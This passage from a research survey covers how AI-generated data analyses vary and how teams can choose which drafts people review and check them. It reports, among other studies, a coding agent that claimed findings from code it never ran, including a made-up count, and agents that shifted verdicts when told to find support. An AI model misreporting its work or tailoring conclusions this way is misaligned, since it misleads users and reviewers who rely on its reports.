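Showing the agents the five top-rated reports had a much larger effect. For the measures on which agents converged, the range of results shrank by 80% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. On efficiency, 71% of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top reports. On volume, 87% of the agents measuring in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those measuring in shares switched to dollars. It is hard to explain switches in both directions by better arguments.

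### Mapping the choices in hundreds of scripts

With hundreds of runs, even finding where they diverged is a large job. Bertran and colleagues sorted the agents' choices into a fixed list of 21 kinds, but in one set of 207 soccer analyses, a third of the 1,120 recorded choices fitted none of them. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, build the list from the code instead:

1. A model marks every passage in a script that makes an analytic decision and links it to any sentence in the report that describes it.
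2. It merges decisions that do the same thing in different words into one "option". Two decisions count as the same only if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged.
3. It groups competing options into a "fork", by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Treating players of medium skin tone as dark-skinned and dropping them are rivals, so they belong to one fork. Adjusting for a player's position and adjusting for the league are compatible, so they belong to different forks.
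4. A person settles doubtful cases, using a viewer that links each option to the original code.

Balaji and colleagues applied this to 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the soccer data. They found 3,946 decisions, which reduced to 777 options in 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Seventeen were "pivotal", meaning at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and were clearly divided over which option to choose.

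The method for calculating standard errors had the strongest association with whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis. But even together, the choices made at 36 decision points predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts when tested on runs not used for fitting. Studies of human analysts have explained even less of the variation. When Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same data on immigration and support for social policy, the analytic choices they catalogued explained less than 2.6% of the variation in estimates.

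For a reviewer, the most useful output may be the list of silent decisions, which appear in the code but not in the report. They made up about 7% to 9% of all decisions, but this figure is uncertain because the rate roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the scripts. The map's outer branches are also unstable. Repeating the grouping on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks. The main branches were more stable, and all 18 forks reached by at least a quarter of analyses reappeared in a second full build.

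### Testing a conclusion against shuffled data

A map of choices doesn't show whether a conclusion depends on the data at all. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving an agent data with nothing to find. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered one yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

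The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with changes that should not affect the answer, such as anonymous column names, extra irrelevant columns or a statement that the user expects a yes. The researchers then shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and the agent did another 100 runs. The "Yes check" tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The "Overlap check" measures how much the scores on real and shuffled data overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a complete match). The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

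A dataset on mortgage lending passed both checks, with an average of 53.5 and an overlap of 0.10. One on California schools had a higher average, 55.8, but failed the overlap check at 0.28. A reviewer who looked only at the averages would have wrongly trusted the schools dataset more.

Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. On the five that failed, the agent's average answer was no, which may be correct. But a user who runs the agent only once could get an unusual answer, since at least one run gave a yes on every dataset. Most classifications settled within five runs, but the three closest cases needed far more.

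Passing both checks shows that the agent responds to some pattern in the data. It doesn't show that the agent has explained the pattern correctly, because shuffling also removes misleading correlations. Fully shuffled data are also an easy comparison. When Rewolinski and colleagues used comparison data with a weak real relationship that explained 1% of the variation, the soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks.

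They also tested whether an agent could judge how stable a conclusion was without rerunning the analysis. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, and most fell between 30 and 70. Judging stability is a different task from judging whether an answer is right, but the result suggests that a team that wants to know how stable a conclusion is should rerun the analysis rather than rely on an agent's estimate.

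### What disagreement and agreement can show

Disagreement among AI analysts does not always mean that a result is uncertain. For trading volume, Gao and Xiao's agents differed mainly because some measured dollars and others measured shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points, compared with 10.69 overall. The data were clear for both measures, and the only doubt was which measure to use for the question. For efficiency, the estimates stayed spread out even among agents that made the same main choice.

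Disagreement can also come from the prompt. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Shuffling the data to break any link between immigration and welfare attitudes reduced the difference to 0.008, and that remaining disagreement can't be evidence about immigration.

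Reviewers would have struggled to spot the problem. Across this and three other questions, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and at least two of three experts on a panel passed 31 of 40 sampled reports. The experts saw a summary of each method, as readers of a published paper would, and often disagreed with one another.

On the same immigration question, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or verdicts. These agents used newer models and usually reported many estimates, whereas Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one of 100, which gave a belief more room to influence the result. These differences may explain why the findings diverge, though neither study tested this. Explicitly telling the agents to find support did have a large effect. Claude Code supported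 the hypothesis in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. Someone comparing only the verdicts would have seen a disagreement that the estimates did not show.

Agreement between analyses can be just as misleading. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 a finance task that 164 human teams had already done. Its estimates were less spread out than the teams' and, on the more complex questions, centred on different values. The model usually fitted a straight-line trend and rarely removed outliers. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices, so consulting them too would have added little. Gao and Xiao found similar agreement when they ran 35 OpenAI Codex agents on their market data. All but one measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. A team using only Codex could have confidently reported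 a fall in trading without learning that its dollar value had risen.

Shared habits don't always narrow the range of methods. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex's methods were as varied as those of human teams, and that Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications as Codex. Huang and colleagues use "AI error" to mean a departure from human practice, and they accept that some departures may avoid human mistakes.

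Bertran and colleagues concede that AI agents may share blind spots and explore different analyses than people would. They recommend publishing the full spread of results and the exact prompts. They also tested whether a written method left important choices open by giving agents the method that one team of human analysts had documented for the soccer data. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference.

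Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

In the refund example, one of the four results is as low as −17%, so m = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is not unusual. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues compared human results with 4,392 AI analyses that had passed review. About 13.5% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the AI analyses. This could mean that people reported selectively, or that they used sound methods the agents seldom tried. Miao and colleagues also found that the human results ranked almost identically against a second collection, built with Codex (a correlation of 0.93). That makes the habits of one model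 a less likely explanation, but Claude and Codex could still neglect the same methods.

Gao and Xiao list the analytic choices directly instead of sampling analysts. In their system, one agent lists the options for a published study, another rejects invalid ones before anyone sees a result, and a third runs a selection of combinations. They tried it on ten published papers, which they keep anonymous. For one paper, 91 of the 192 analyses (47%) supported the published finding, but 90 of those 91 agreed because they shared a flaw, since they also detected an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it.

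The list of valid options also depends on which model draws it up. When GPT-5.6-sol repeated the whole process, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On another paper, none of the original run's 180 analyses supported the published finding, but GPT-5.6-sol chose a different significance test and put support at 38%. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models and caution against treating the results as automated verdicts.

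## Choosing which drafts a person reviews

Reviewing every draft would use up much of the time the model saved, but without any review, every error would get through. Under selective review, a score or rule picks the drafts a person checks, and the team accepts the rest as they are.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of drafts a team accepts without review. Selective risk is the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. Suppose a team ranks ten drafts by confidence score and later finds that the third, eighth and tenth were wrong.

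| Accepted without review | Coverage | Wrong drafts accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always. Here, cutting coverage from 70% to 40% raises the risk, because the team sends three correct drafts to review and still accepts the incorrect draft ranked third. Lonkar's theoretical paper *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore advises teams to measure the curve, choose a threshold on one set of labeled cases and test it once on another.

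High accuracy on the cases a system clears automatically means little unless we also know what share it cleared. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested selective review on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using a word-frequency classifier to predict whether the court had found a violation. The tuned system was right on 96.8% of the cases it cleared automatically, and its uncaught errors made up 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it cleared only about 16% of them. The court found a violation in about 90% of the 1,000 cases, so always predicting a violation would have been right about 90% of the time with no review.

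### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the calibrated chance that a draft is correct, d the chance that a reviewer catches and fixes an error, L the loss from an error and R the cost of a review. If the team accepts the draft, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it reviews the draft, it pays R and still suffers the loss when the draft is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, so the expected cost is R + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper option when:

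(1 − p) × d × L > R

Solving for p gives the threshold. The team should review a draft when p is below 1 − R / (d × L).

Suppose an error costs $400 and a review costs $20. If the reviewer catches every error, a draft is worth reviewing when its probability of being correct is below 1 − 20/400, or 0.95. This threshold falls to 0.90 if the reviewer catches half of all errors, and to 0.80 if the reviewer catches a quarter. Teams with weaker reviewers should therefore send them fewer drafts, since each review prevents less loss.

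The formula assumes that the score is calibrated, that reviewers are equally good at catching every error, and that they never spoil a correct draft. GPT-4o's stated confidence on table questions averaged 99.5%, but it got 76% right, so a threshold of 0.95 would have sent almost nothing to review. If reviewers catch half of the errors but also spoil 2% of correct drafts, and each spoiled draft costs the same $400, the threshold drops from 0.90 to about 0.87.

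Lonkar derives a similar rule but gives every reviewed item the same leftover error rate, r, so review is worthwhile when p is below 1 − r − R/L. With r at 5%, the threshold is again 0.90. The two rules differ for near-certain drafts. Under Lonkar's rule, a draft with a 99% chance of being right has only a 95% chance after review, so the fixed rate implicitly allows for reviewers introducing errors. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers correct an error, accept an error or change something that was right. A team needs those counts to estimate d and the rate at which reviewers make correct drafts wrong.

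If the score isn't calibrated, a team can find the threshold by trial. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation, where a model decides whether posts break a platform's rules. They tried a range of thresholds on labeled posts and kept the one with the lowest weighted total of reviews and missed errors. They counted each review as about 0.64 of a missed error and assumed that reviewers catch every error they see. The formula would put the threshold at 0.36, but the threshold with the lowest total was consistently near 0.5. This may be because the scores did not match the true probabilities, in which case the trial gave the better threshold.

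### Working within a fixed budget

A team can use the threshold to decide which reviews are worth doing, but it may not have enough reviewers to do them all. It then has to rank the drafts and review them in order until time runs out.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 charts are wrong, the team can review 200, and its reviewers catch 60% of the wrong charts they review. A random selection of 200 would contain about 20 wrong charts. Suppose a selection of 200 based on a confidence score contains 50.

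| | Random selection | Selection by score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the queue | 20 | 50 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 12 | 30 |
| Errors reviewers see but miss | 8 | 20 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 80 | 50 |
| Errors remaining | 88 | 70 |

Selecting drafts by score catches more than twice as many errors as random selection, but 70 remain. With the costs used above, the 200 reviews cost $4,000 and prevent $12,000 in losses, while the same number of random reviews would prevent $4,800.

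Better reviewing can help as much as better ranking. If the review queue contains 50 errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, they catch 30. They would catch 45 if a better score put 75 errors in the queue, or if they caught 90% of the original 50.

About 6% of the remaining 800 charts are wrong, so each extra review of a chart picked at random would cost $20 and prevent an average loss of $15. To catch the other 50 errors without losing money, the team needs another way to tell which charts are suspect.

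### How many errors reach the queue

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a small model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the chance that the answer is correct. It runs once per answer and needs no access to the other model's internals, so customers of commercial models can use it. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On 1,953 held-out answers to questions about science, mathematics, general knowledge and images, its AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the answering models' stated confidence.

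They also sorted 1,930 answers into three tiers, as a simulation of how a financial firm might use the scores.

| Tier | Share of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Green (use) | 30% | 95.3% |
| Yellow (verify) | 11% | 72.9% |
| Red (unreliable) | 59% | 12.1% |

The separation is impressive but may be too optimistic. The answers came from nine general benchmarks, including competition mathematics and trivia, and few concerned finance. The held-out test set contains only about 900 answers from those benchmarks, so more than half of the 1,930 must have come from outside it. If some of those were in the training data, the tiers would look better separated than they would on new questions.

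The results were more modest on held-out answers from three models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5), where people would have to review 78% to 79% of the answers to reach 95% accuracy overall. One reason is that the questions were difficult, and the models got only about half of them right. A team whose drafts are already 90% correct would have far fewer errors to remove.

Hayes and colleagues must also have assumed imperfect reviewers to get the 78% figure. GPT-5-mini's top tier held 35% of its answers, and 12% of those were wrong, or about 4% of all its answers. If reviewers fixed every error in the other tiers, overall accuracy would be about 96% with only 65% of the answers reviewed. Hayes and colleagues don't say how accurate they assumed reviewers to be, so another team can't use the 78% to plan its own workload.

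Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.651 on 118 answers to questions about charts in scientific papers. This is the most relevant result for chart review and one of the weakest. Pinocchio's input normally includes the names of the benchmark and the answering model. Without them, its overall AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. The lower figure is probably closer to what an office would get, since an office's questions don't come from a benchmark.

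Pinocchio transferred fairly well to 13 models outside its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814, but its probabilities needed adjusting. For four of those models, rescaling with 100 labeled answers cut the calibration error from 0.26 to about 0.08. A team using the threshold formula would need to rescale the probabilities with its own labeled drafts.

Wang tested a different way to fill the queue, using probes that read a model's activations. The table shows the share of errors that would reach reviewers if they could check 20% of the answers to questions about company filings. "Unanimous errors" are wrong answers that the model repeated in all eight extra samples.

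| Model | All errors, P(True) | All errors, probe | Unanimous errors, P(True) | Unanimous errors, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

Random selection would put about 20% of the errors in the review queue. Even a perfect ranking would include only 50% to 66% of them, because the models made more errors than the review limit allowed people to check. For Qwen and Gemma, the probe was clearly better than P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. For Llama, combining P(True) with token probabilities worked as well as the probe on errors overall.

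The probe helped most with unanimous errors. P(True) put only 7% of Llama's unanimous errors in the review queue, fewer than random selection would have. This may be because the model also gave those answers a high probability of being true, which ranked them low for review.

These figures count errors that reach the queue, and no reviewers took part. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors they saw, the probe's figure for Qwen would fall from 45% to 27%.

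### Why the likeliest error may not come first

Suppose one draft has a 90% chance of being wrong, but the reviewer has only a 10% chance of fixing any error because the source data are unclear. Another has a 40% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer has about a 90% chance of fixing any error by comparing one number with a table. If either error would cost $400, reviewing the first draft prevents an expected loss of $36, and reviewing the second prevents $144. A queue sorted only by the chance of error would put them in the wrong order.

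Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by:

review value = (risk × ease of repair × severity) / review cost

This closely matches the threshold formula, with ease of repair in place of d and severity in place of L. However, the team ranks drafts by the ratio of benefit to cost instead of reviewing every draft whose benefit exceeds its cost.

The test used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone put about 142 wrong answers in the queue, and ranking by review value put in 144. But the study's rules counted only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue as repairable, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue.

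Despite the improvement, the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%, because the new queue favored wrong numbers, which were easy to fix and had the lowest severity rating. In one run, it left out all 60 answers that overstated a finding's scope, an error with twice that severity rating.

The test's result also follows partly from its assumptions. Park and colleagues set the ease-of-repair values by hand, assigning 1.00 to wrong numbers and 0.09 to overstated scope. They then counted wrong numbers as repairable and overstated scope as never repairable. Raising the components of ease of repair by 0.2 for every error type erased the advantage. No human reviewers took part, so the test didn't measure which errors people can fix.

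Their measure also gives no credit for withholding a bad answer. A reviewer who can't correct a chart can still keep it out of a report, which prevents most of the harm. A team should therefore estimate d as the chance that a reviewer stops the error from causing a loss, by fixing or rejecting the draft. The 10% in the example might then be much higher.

### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

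A system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is too low, and the question can then go to a person. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for giving statistical guarantees about a model's errors, and it can set the threshold for abstaining. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, applied one such method to 508 questions about 19 databases:

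1. A model writes 50 queries for each question, and the software groups them by result. The largest group supplies the answer, and its share of the queries is the confidence score.
2. The researchers take half the questions, 254, with answers already graded. They find the lowest threshold at which the system would answer no more than 24 of them wrongly.
3. On a new question, the system answers only if its score reaches that threshold.

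The limit of 24 wrong answers comes from the 10% target. If w is the number of wrong answers and n the number of graded questions, the method requires (w + 1) / (n + 1) to be at most 0.10. With 24 wrong answers, this is 25/255, or 0.098, and with 25 it would be 0.102. Adding 1 to each count allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong.

The system then gives wrong answers to at most 10% of new questions on average. Unlike the cost formula, this guarantee holds even if the confidence score is badly calibrated, because the method only counts errors at each threshold. If the score is a poor guide to correctness, the system abstains more often.

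The 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If it answers half of them, up to 20% of the answers people receive could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the graded ones. A team that sets the threshold using questions about sales can't assume the guarantee will hold for questions about staff.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, use conformal methods earlier in the process, when a model picks the tables and columns for a query. The model they trained gave its picks probabilities close to 1 whether they were right or wrong, so they look for signs of error in its activations instead. Correcting just one or two wrong picks was enough to fix more than 90% of the faulty selections. The system can therefore stop at a doubtful pick and ask the user,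 for example, whether "race" means a race's name or its ID number.

A question like that would have settled what Alex meant by "items". But a guarantee about tables and columns doesn't cover the finished query. When Chen and colleagues gave a query-writing system exactly the right tables and columns, it got only 72% of the queries right.

### Who decides what counts as correct

A conformal guarantee limits only the errors that the grader marks as errors. In Liu and colleagues' main test, the grader ran each query and a reference query on the one database supplied with the benchmark and accepted the query if the results matched. Two queries that mean different things can return the same result by chance, as with Alex's three rows. When the researchers graded the same answers on dozens of databases per subject, the measured error rate rose by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model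 and on how they split the questions.

Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models without seeing either grade. The table shows the share of questions each system answered wrongly under the three sets of labels, with the threshold set to keep that share at or below 10%.

| Model | One database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

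The experts found that the systems made about twice as many errors as promised. The stricter grading didn't solve the problem, since the error rate it gave was too low for one model and too high for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted and agreed with only about 37% of its rejections.

Some of the reference queries were faulty. One question asked for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searched for the name in lower case and found nothing, because the database stores it with capitals. The model found the number, but the grader marked its answer wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query.

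The choice of grader also affects which confidence score looks best. Scores based on agreement between query results always looked better when the researchers graded the answers on the same databases they had used to group the queries. For XiYan-32B, grouping on many databases instead of one appeared to raise AUROC by 8.3 points under this grading, but the gain was 1.5 points by the experts' labels and could have been due to chance.

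The expert results cover only two models and a single run, and the researchers did not decide to calculate these error rates until they had collected the labels. All four models in the study come from the Qwen family, but the basic problem would apply to any model. A company that wants a guarantee about its own analyses needs people who understand its questions to grade the calibration answers. A few hundred well-graded answers would be more useful than thousands with doubtful grades.

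### When the model is confident and wrong

The main objection to selective review is that it misses confident errors. Four out of five samples gave Alex the wrong answer of 5, so a team that reviewed only answers with less than 80% agreement would have accepted it. A separate scoring model doesn't remove the problem. Out of 1,953 test answers, Pinocchio gave 48 wrong ones a score above 0.9. Many of these were answers about images, including five about scientific charts, that read well but didn't match the picture.

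Lowering the acceptance threshold would not help much, because these errors occur in some of the highest-scoring drafts. A team needs a way to find them that doesn't rely on confidence.

The team can choose drafts by how much an error would cost, which is L in the threshold formula. If an error in a chart for the board could cost $40,000 and reviewers catch half of all errors, the threshold rises to 0.999, so in practice the team should review every such chart, however high the model's confidence. For a casual query where an error costs $30, a $20 review would never be worth the money.

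Lonkar suggests sorting outputs into classes by how much damage an error could do in their intended use. A wrong date matters little in a search index but a great deal when it sets a filing deadline. Lonkar also argues for a separate error limit for each critical kind of output, because a good average can hide a serious weakness. A model that gets every chart title right and one account number in ten wrong may still score well overall.

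Fault flags from automatic checks are useful because they don't depend on the model's confidence. An upper limit of three returned products would catch Alex's 5, even if every sample agreed on it. The system in *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs fixed checks on each query's syntax, logic and data quality, then uses agreement between results to decide whether to release an answer or compare the candidates more closely. A model makes that comparison, but a team could send those cases to a person instead.

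Flags can be worth following even when most of them are false alarms. With a $400 loss, a $20 review and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, reviewing flagged drafts saves more than it costs if more than one in twelve is wrong. GPT-4.1 would meet that threshold in the earlier example, where about one in five of its flags for possibly misleading charts was correct. But it would flag around 440 of 1,000 charts, more than twice as many as the team can review, so the team would still need to rank the flagged charts by likely loss.

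In a random audit, the team reviews a small random sample of the drafts it would otherwise accept. In the budget example, 20 such drafts would contain only about one error, so an audit's main purpose is to estimate how often accepted drafts contain errors despite all these measures.

A team that checks n drafts and finds no errors can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 drafts, that limit is 3%. Lonkar calculates that a team would need to check about 2,995 drafts and find no errors to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

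Those figures hold only if the auditors notice every error. If they catch only 60%, a clean audit of 100 drafts is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 5%. The figures also depend on errors being independent, but drafts built on the same table or template often share a fault, so 100 of them may provide much less information than 100 unrelated drafts. A team can learn more from an audit by spreading it across different tables and types of request, and can use the graded drafts to recalibrate the confidence score.

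## How analysts check a draft and the tools that help them

Sending the right drafts to a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer approves the errors in them. The cost formula for selective review treats the chance of catching an error as a single number, d, but that chance depends on what the reviewer looks at and in what order.

### Checking the procedure and checking the data

A reviewer can check what the AI did, which Gu and colleagues call a procedure-oriented approach, or whether the data make sense, which they call data-oriented. To check the procedure behind Alex's chart, a reviewer reads the assistant's explanation and its code, which keeps November's returned orders and adds up the units. To check the data, the reviewer opens the table and looks at the returned orders.

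Some faults are much easier to find in the data, and others in the AI's steps. In one analysis that Gu and colleagues used, a user asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI missed everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". Filtering on the brand "Nivea" looks sensible in the code, so the missing products are noticeable only in the product table. In another analysis, the AI should have averaged the fares for each time of day before picking the cheapest time, but it used the single lowest fare instead. That mistake is easier to find in the steps, because a table of lowest fares looks as plausible as a table of averages.

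### Twenty-two analysts and ten prepared analyses

Gu and colleagues describe their 2024 study as the first to examine how people verify AI-written analyses. They ran requests written by data scientists through Code Interpreter and chose ten of the answers, eight of which were wrong. Twenty-two professionals then each spent about 40 minutes checking one to four answers while thinking aloud.

The left side of the screen showed the AI's explanation, with the code hidden until the participant opened it. The right side showed the original table, the result and a table for each major intermediate step, and participants could sort and filter all of them. They could not ask the AI follow-up questions, but they had a written statement of what the analysis was supposed to find, and they had done a practice task with a deliberate error that warned them to be careful. These were favourable conditions,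 because reviewers in an ordinary office often have neither the statement nor the warning.

Participants made 52 checks, 41 of which began with the procedure. They also used the tables at this stage, but mostly to confirm that a step had worked. They tended to question the data only after something looked wrong. In 31 cases, a participant had noticed a possible issue but not yet reached a verdict. In 17 of these, they turned mainly to the data next, and in 13 of those 17 they had been following the procedure until then. For example, one software engineer realized that the AI had not considered Nivea Men, then filtered the original table to see what was missing.

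With this order, nothing prompts the reviewer to question the data if the explanation reads well, so a fluent explanation of the wrong calculation may get the lightest check.

Participants often first doubted a result because it seemed wrong given their general knowledge. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another said 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions, which it did only in some tasks. With a hotel dataset, for example, the AI wrote that it was "assuming" a column held each hotel's rank in 2021, and two participants spotted that it had misread the column. Two interfaces in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) let the analyst edit the assumptions directly.

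Participants' backgrounds affected how they checked the AI's work. Two who were comfortable with code treated the task as a code review, while several with long experience of large datasets went to the tables. Not knowing Python, the language of the AI's code, didn't necessarily stop participants from checking the analysis. One technology strategist who had never used it worked out how to answer the question in SQL, then compared those steps with the AI's explanation and comments. Participants who couldn't translate the analysis into familiar terms were less sure of their verdicts. Those used to looking for errors in their own work tended to start with a plan.

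Gu and colleagues don't give an overall detection rate, but their appendix records the sequence of steps in each check. In 11 of the 39 checks of a wrong analysis, the participant reached a verdict or ran out of time without noting an issue. This is only a rough guide to how many errors were missed, because a participant could reject an answer without first noting an issue. Two of the four people who checked the returned-goods answer noted an issue.

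The program manager who approved the answer of 5 did start with the data, but then relied on the AI's own explanation and code to decide what the right result should be, so the answer was bound to match.

A sanity check can fail in a similar way. One finance manager wanted to check whether the percentages in a table of shows by genre and language added up to 100. The AI had divided by the wrong totals, but the table would have passed because its percentages still added up to 100 along the table's other dimension.

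The study was qualitative, took place at one company and used data that was new to participants. It also covered tables rather than AI-drawn charts. It is better evidence of how capable people miss errors than of how often they miss them.

### What chart designers and business users do

Spivak and colleagues asked their 18 visualization practitioners how they check a model's work. Eight look for visible errors. Five spot-check data points, and five compare descriptive statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data. Four run the code themselves, three compare the result with the raw data, three have a model check the work, and two read the code.

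People happened to mention these checks in interviews averaging 28 minutes, so some probably do more than they said and others less. Still, the most common check also takes the least effort, and it can't reveal an error that leaves the chart looking normal.

Most of the practitioners said they do not fully trust the model, and ten share its output only after changing or verifying it. But they often can't read the code behind a chart. Chatbots may return a finished chart without showing the code, and some of the designers work in Excel or Tableau and don't write code.

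Business users have more trouble. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals AI-written analyses of marketing data, with the code explained in plain language. They repeatedly warned participants that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to find some, but participants still frequently missed critical flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognize. Since participants had been told to look for mistakes, it is hard to blame the misses on inattention alone, as one might with the untrained ChatGPT users who tried to verify something only three times in 60 sessions.

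Virk and Liu then divided the responses into clear steps and listed alternatives for each decision. This helped, but participants often struggled to reason through the steps and alternatives. The researchers conclude that business professionals cannot reliably verify such analyses on their own.

### More drafts than people can check

Reviewers need time to look for errors as well as the skill to find them. Dhanoa, Dai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 dashboard experts in 14 countries between November 2025 and August 2026 for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI*. Seven said that AI-generated charts look convincing but are hard to verify. One consultant had found an incorrect performance figure in a mock-up dashboard. It had been typed directly into the code, so new data would never have corrected it.

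Six of the experts said that evaluating many generated designs is laborious. For example, if a careful check takes 20 minutes, one person can check 18 charts in a six-hour day. An agent that drafts 60 charts a day would then add 42 unchecked charts to the backlog each day. The consultant also questioned whether several hours of prompting that felt productive had saved any time.

Analysts can have a model do some of the checking. A software developer in the study described using a language model as a judge alongside weekly testing sessions with people. Analysts can also check an analysis once, mark it as approved and have colleagues reuse it. The same developer said that reports had become easier to create, which had already led to many showing the same information, and people had to certify which ones were authoritative. The consultant expected that someone would still have to discuss a dashboard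 with its intended users and sign off before it went into production.

If someone approves a chart of returned products and a colleague later changes the filter, the approval mark may remain even though nobody has reviewed the new version. Dhanoa and colleagues recommend that software display each dashboard's owner, data dependencies and maintenance status, and that it keep a record of how an AI-generated view was made. The interviews are useful for identifying such problems, but they did not measure how many errors get through or whether any of these remedies work.

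### From a plotted value back to its rows

Provenance is the record that links a displayed value to its source rows, filters and calculations. In a tool with a full provenance display, Alex could click the bar at 5 and see something like this:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source rows | Product A, 2 units, Returned; Product B, 3 units, Returned |
| Filters | Ordered in November; status is "Returned" |
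| Calculation | Sum of "Units ordered" |

Alex would no longer have to read code to learn that the 5 is a number of units. Dhanoa and colleagues propose such a display and another that highlights what changed after an AI edit, but they have not tested either.

Each part of the record exposes different faults. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in four of ten chatbot statements. In one, the code correctly calculated that the United States had 1,844 times as many sessions as Colombia, but the chatbot wrote "over 2,000 times". A link from the sentence to the calculated value makes that mistake obvious. In another, the chatbot described people aged 45 to 70 using figures for all ages, because the code lacked an age filter. The sentence matches the calculated value, so the reader has to notice that the age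 filter is missing from the list of filters, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ.

The record also needs to include joins. Fekete and colleagues point out that a display that combines several tables into one can hide how they are connected and lead to aggregation errors. If the assistant had joined the orders and parcels tables, the record would need to show that product B appears twice because its order went out in two boxes.

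The record also has to come from the software that ran the analysis, not from the model's description of it. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Code with the now old Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 2,000 news articles. In three of six sessions that required several linked analyses, the agent never ran its code but reported findings as if it had, including a made-up count of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci. In another session, the code ran but cut the text short without warning and covered only 500 to 700 articles. Counting the rows entering and leaving each step would have exposed both problems, which the agent's own report did not reveal.

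Intermediate tables provide some of this information, and most participants in Gu and colleagues' study used them. But the study had no comparison group without the tables, so it can't show how many more errors the tables helped people find. Three participants distrusted the tables or summary charts because they couldn't tell how these had been made. A label distinguishing what ordinary software calculated from what the model wrote would address that doubt.

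### Following a long agent run

A small panel can hold the provenance record for one bar in a chart, but an agent that works for an hour on several lines of inquiry produces dozens of tables, charts and findings, and the reviewer may not know where to start.

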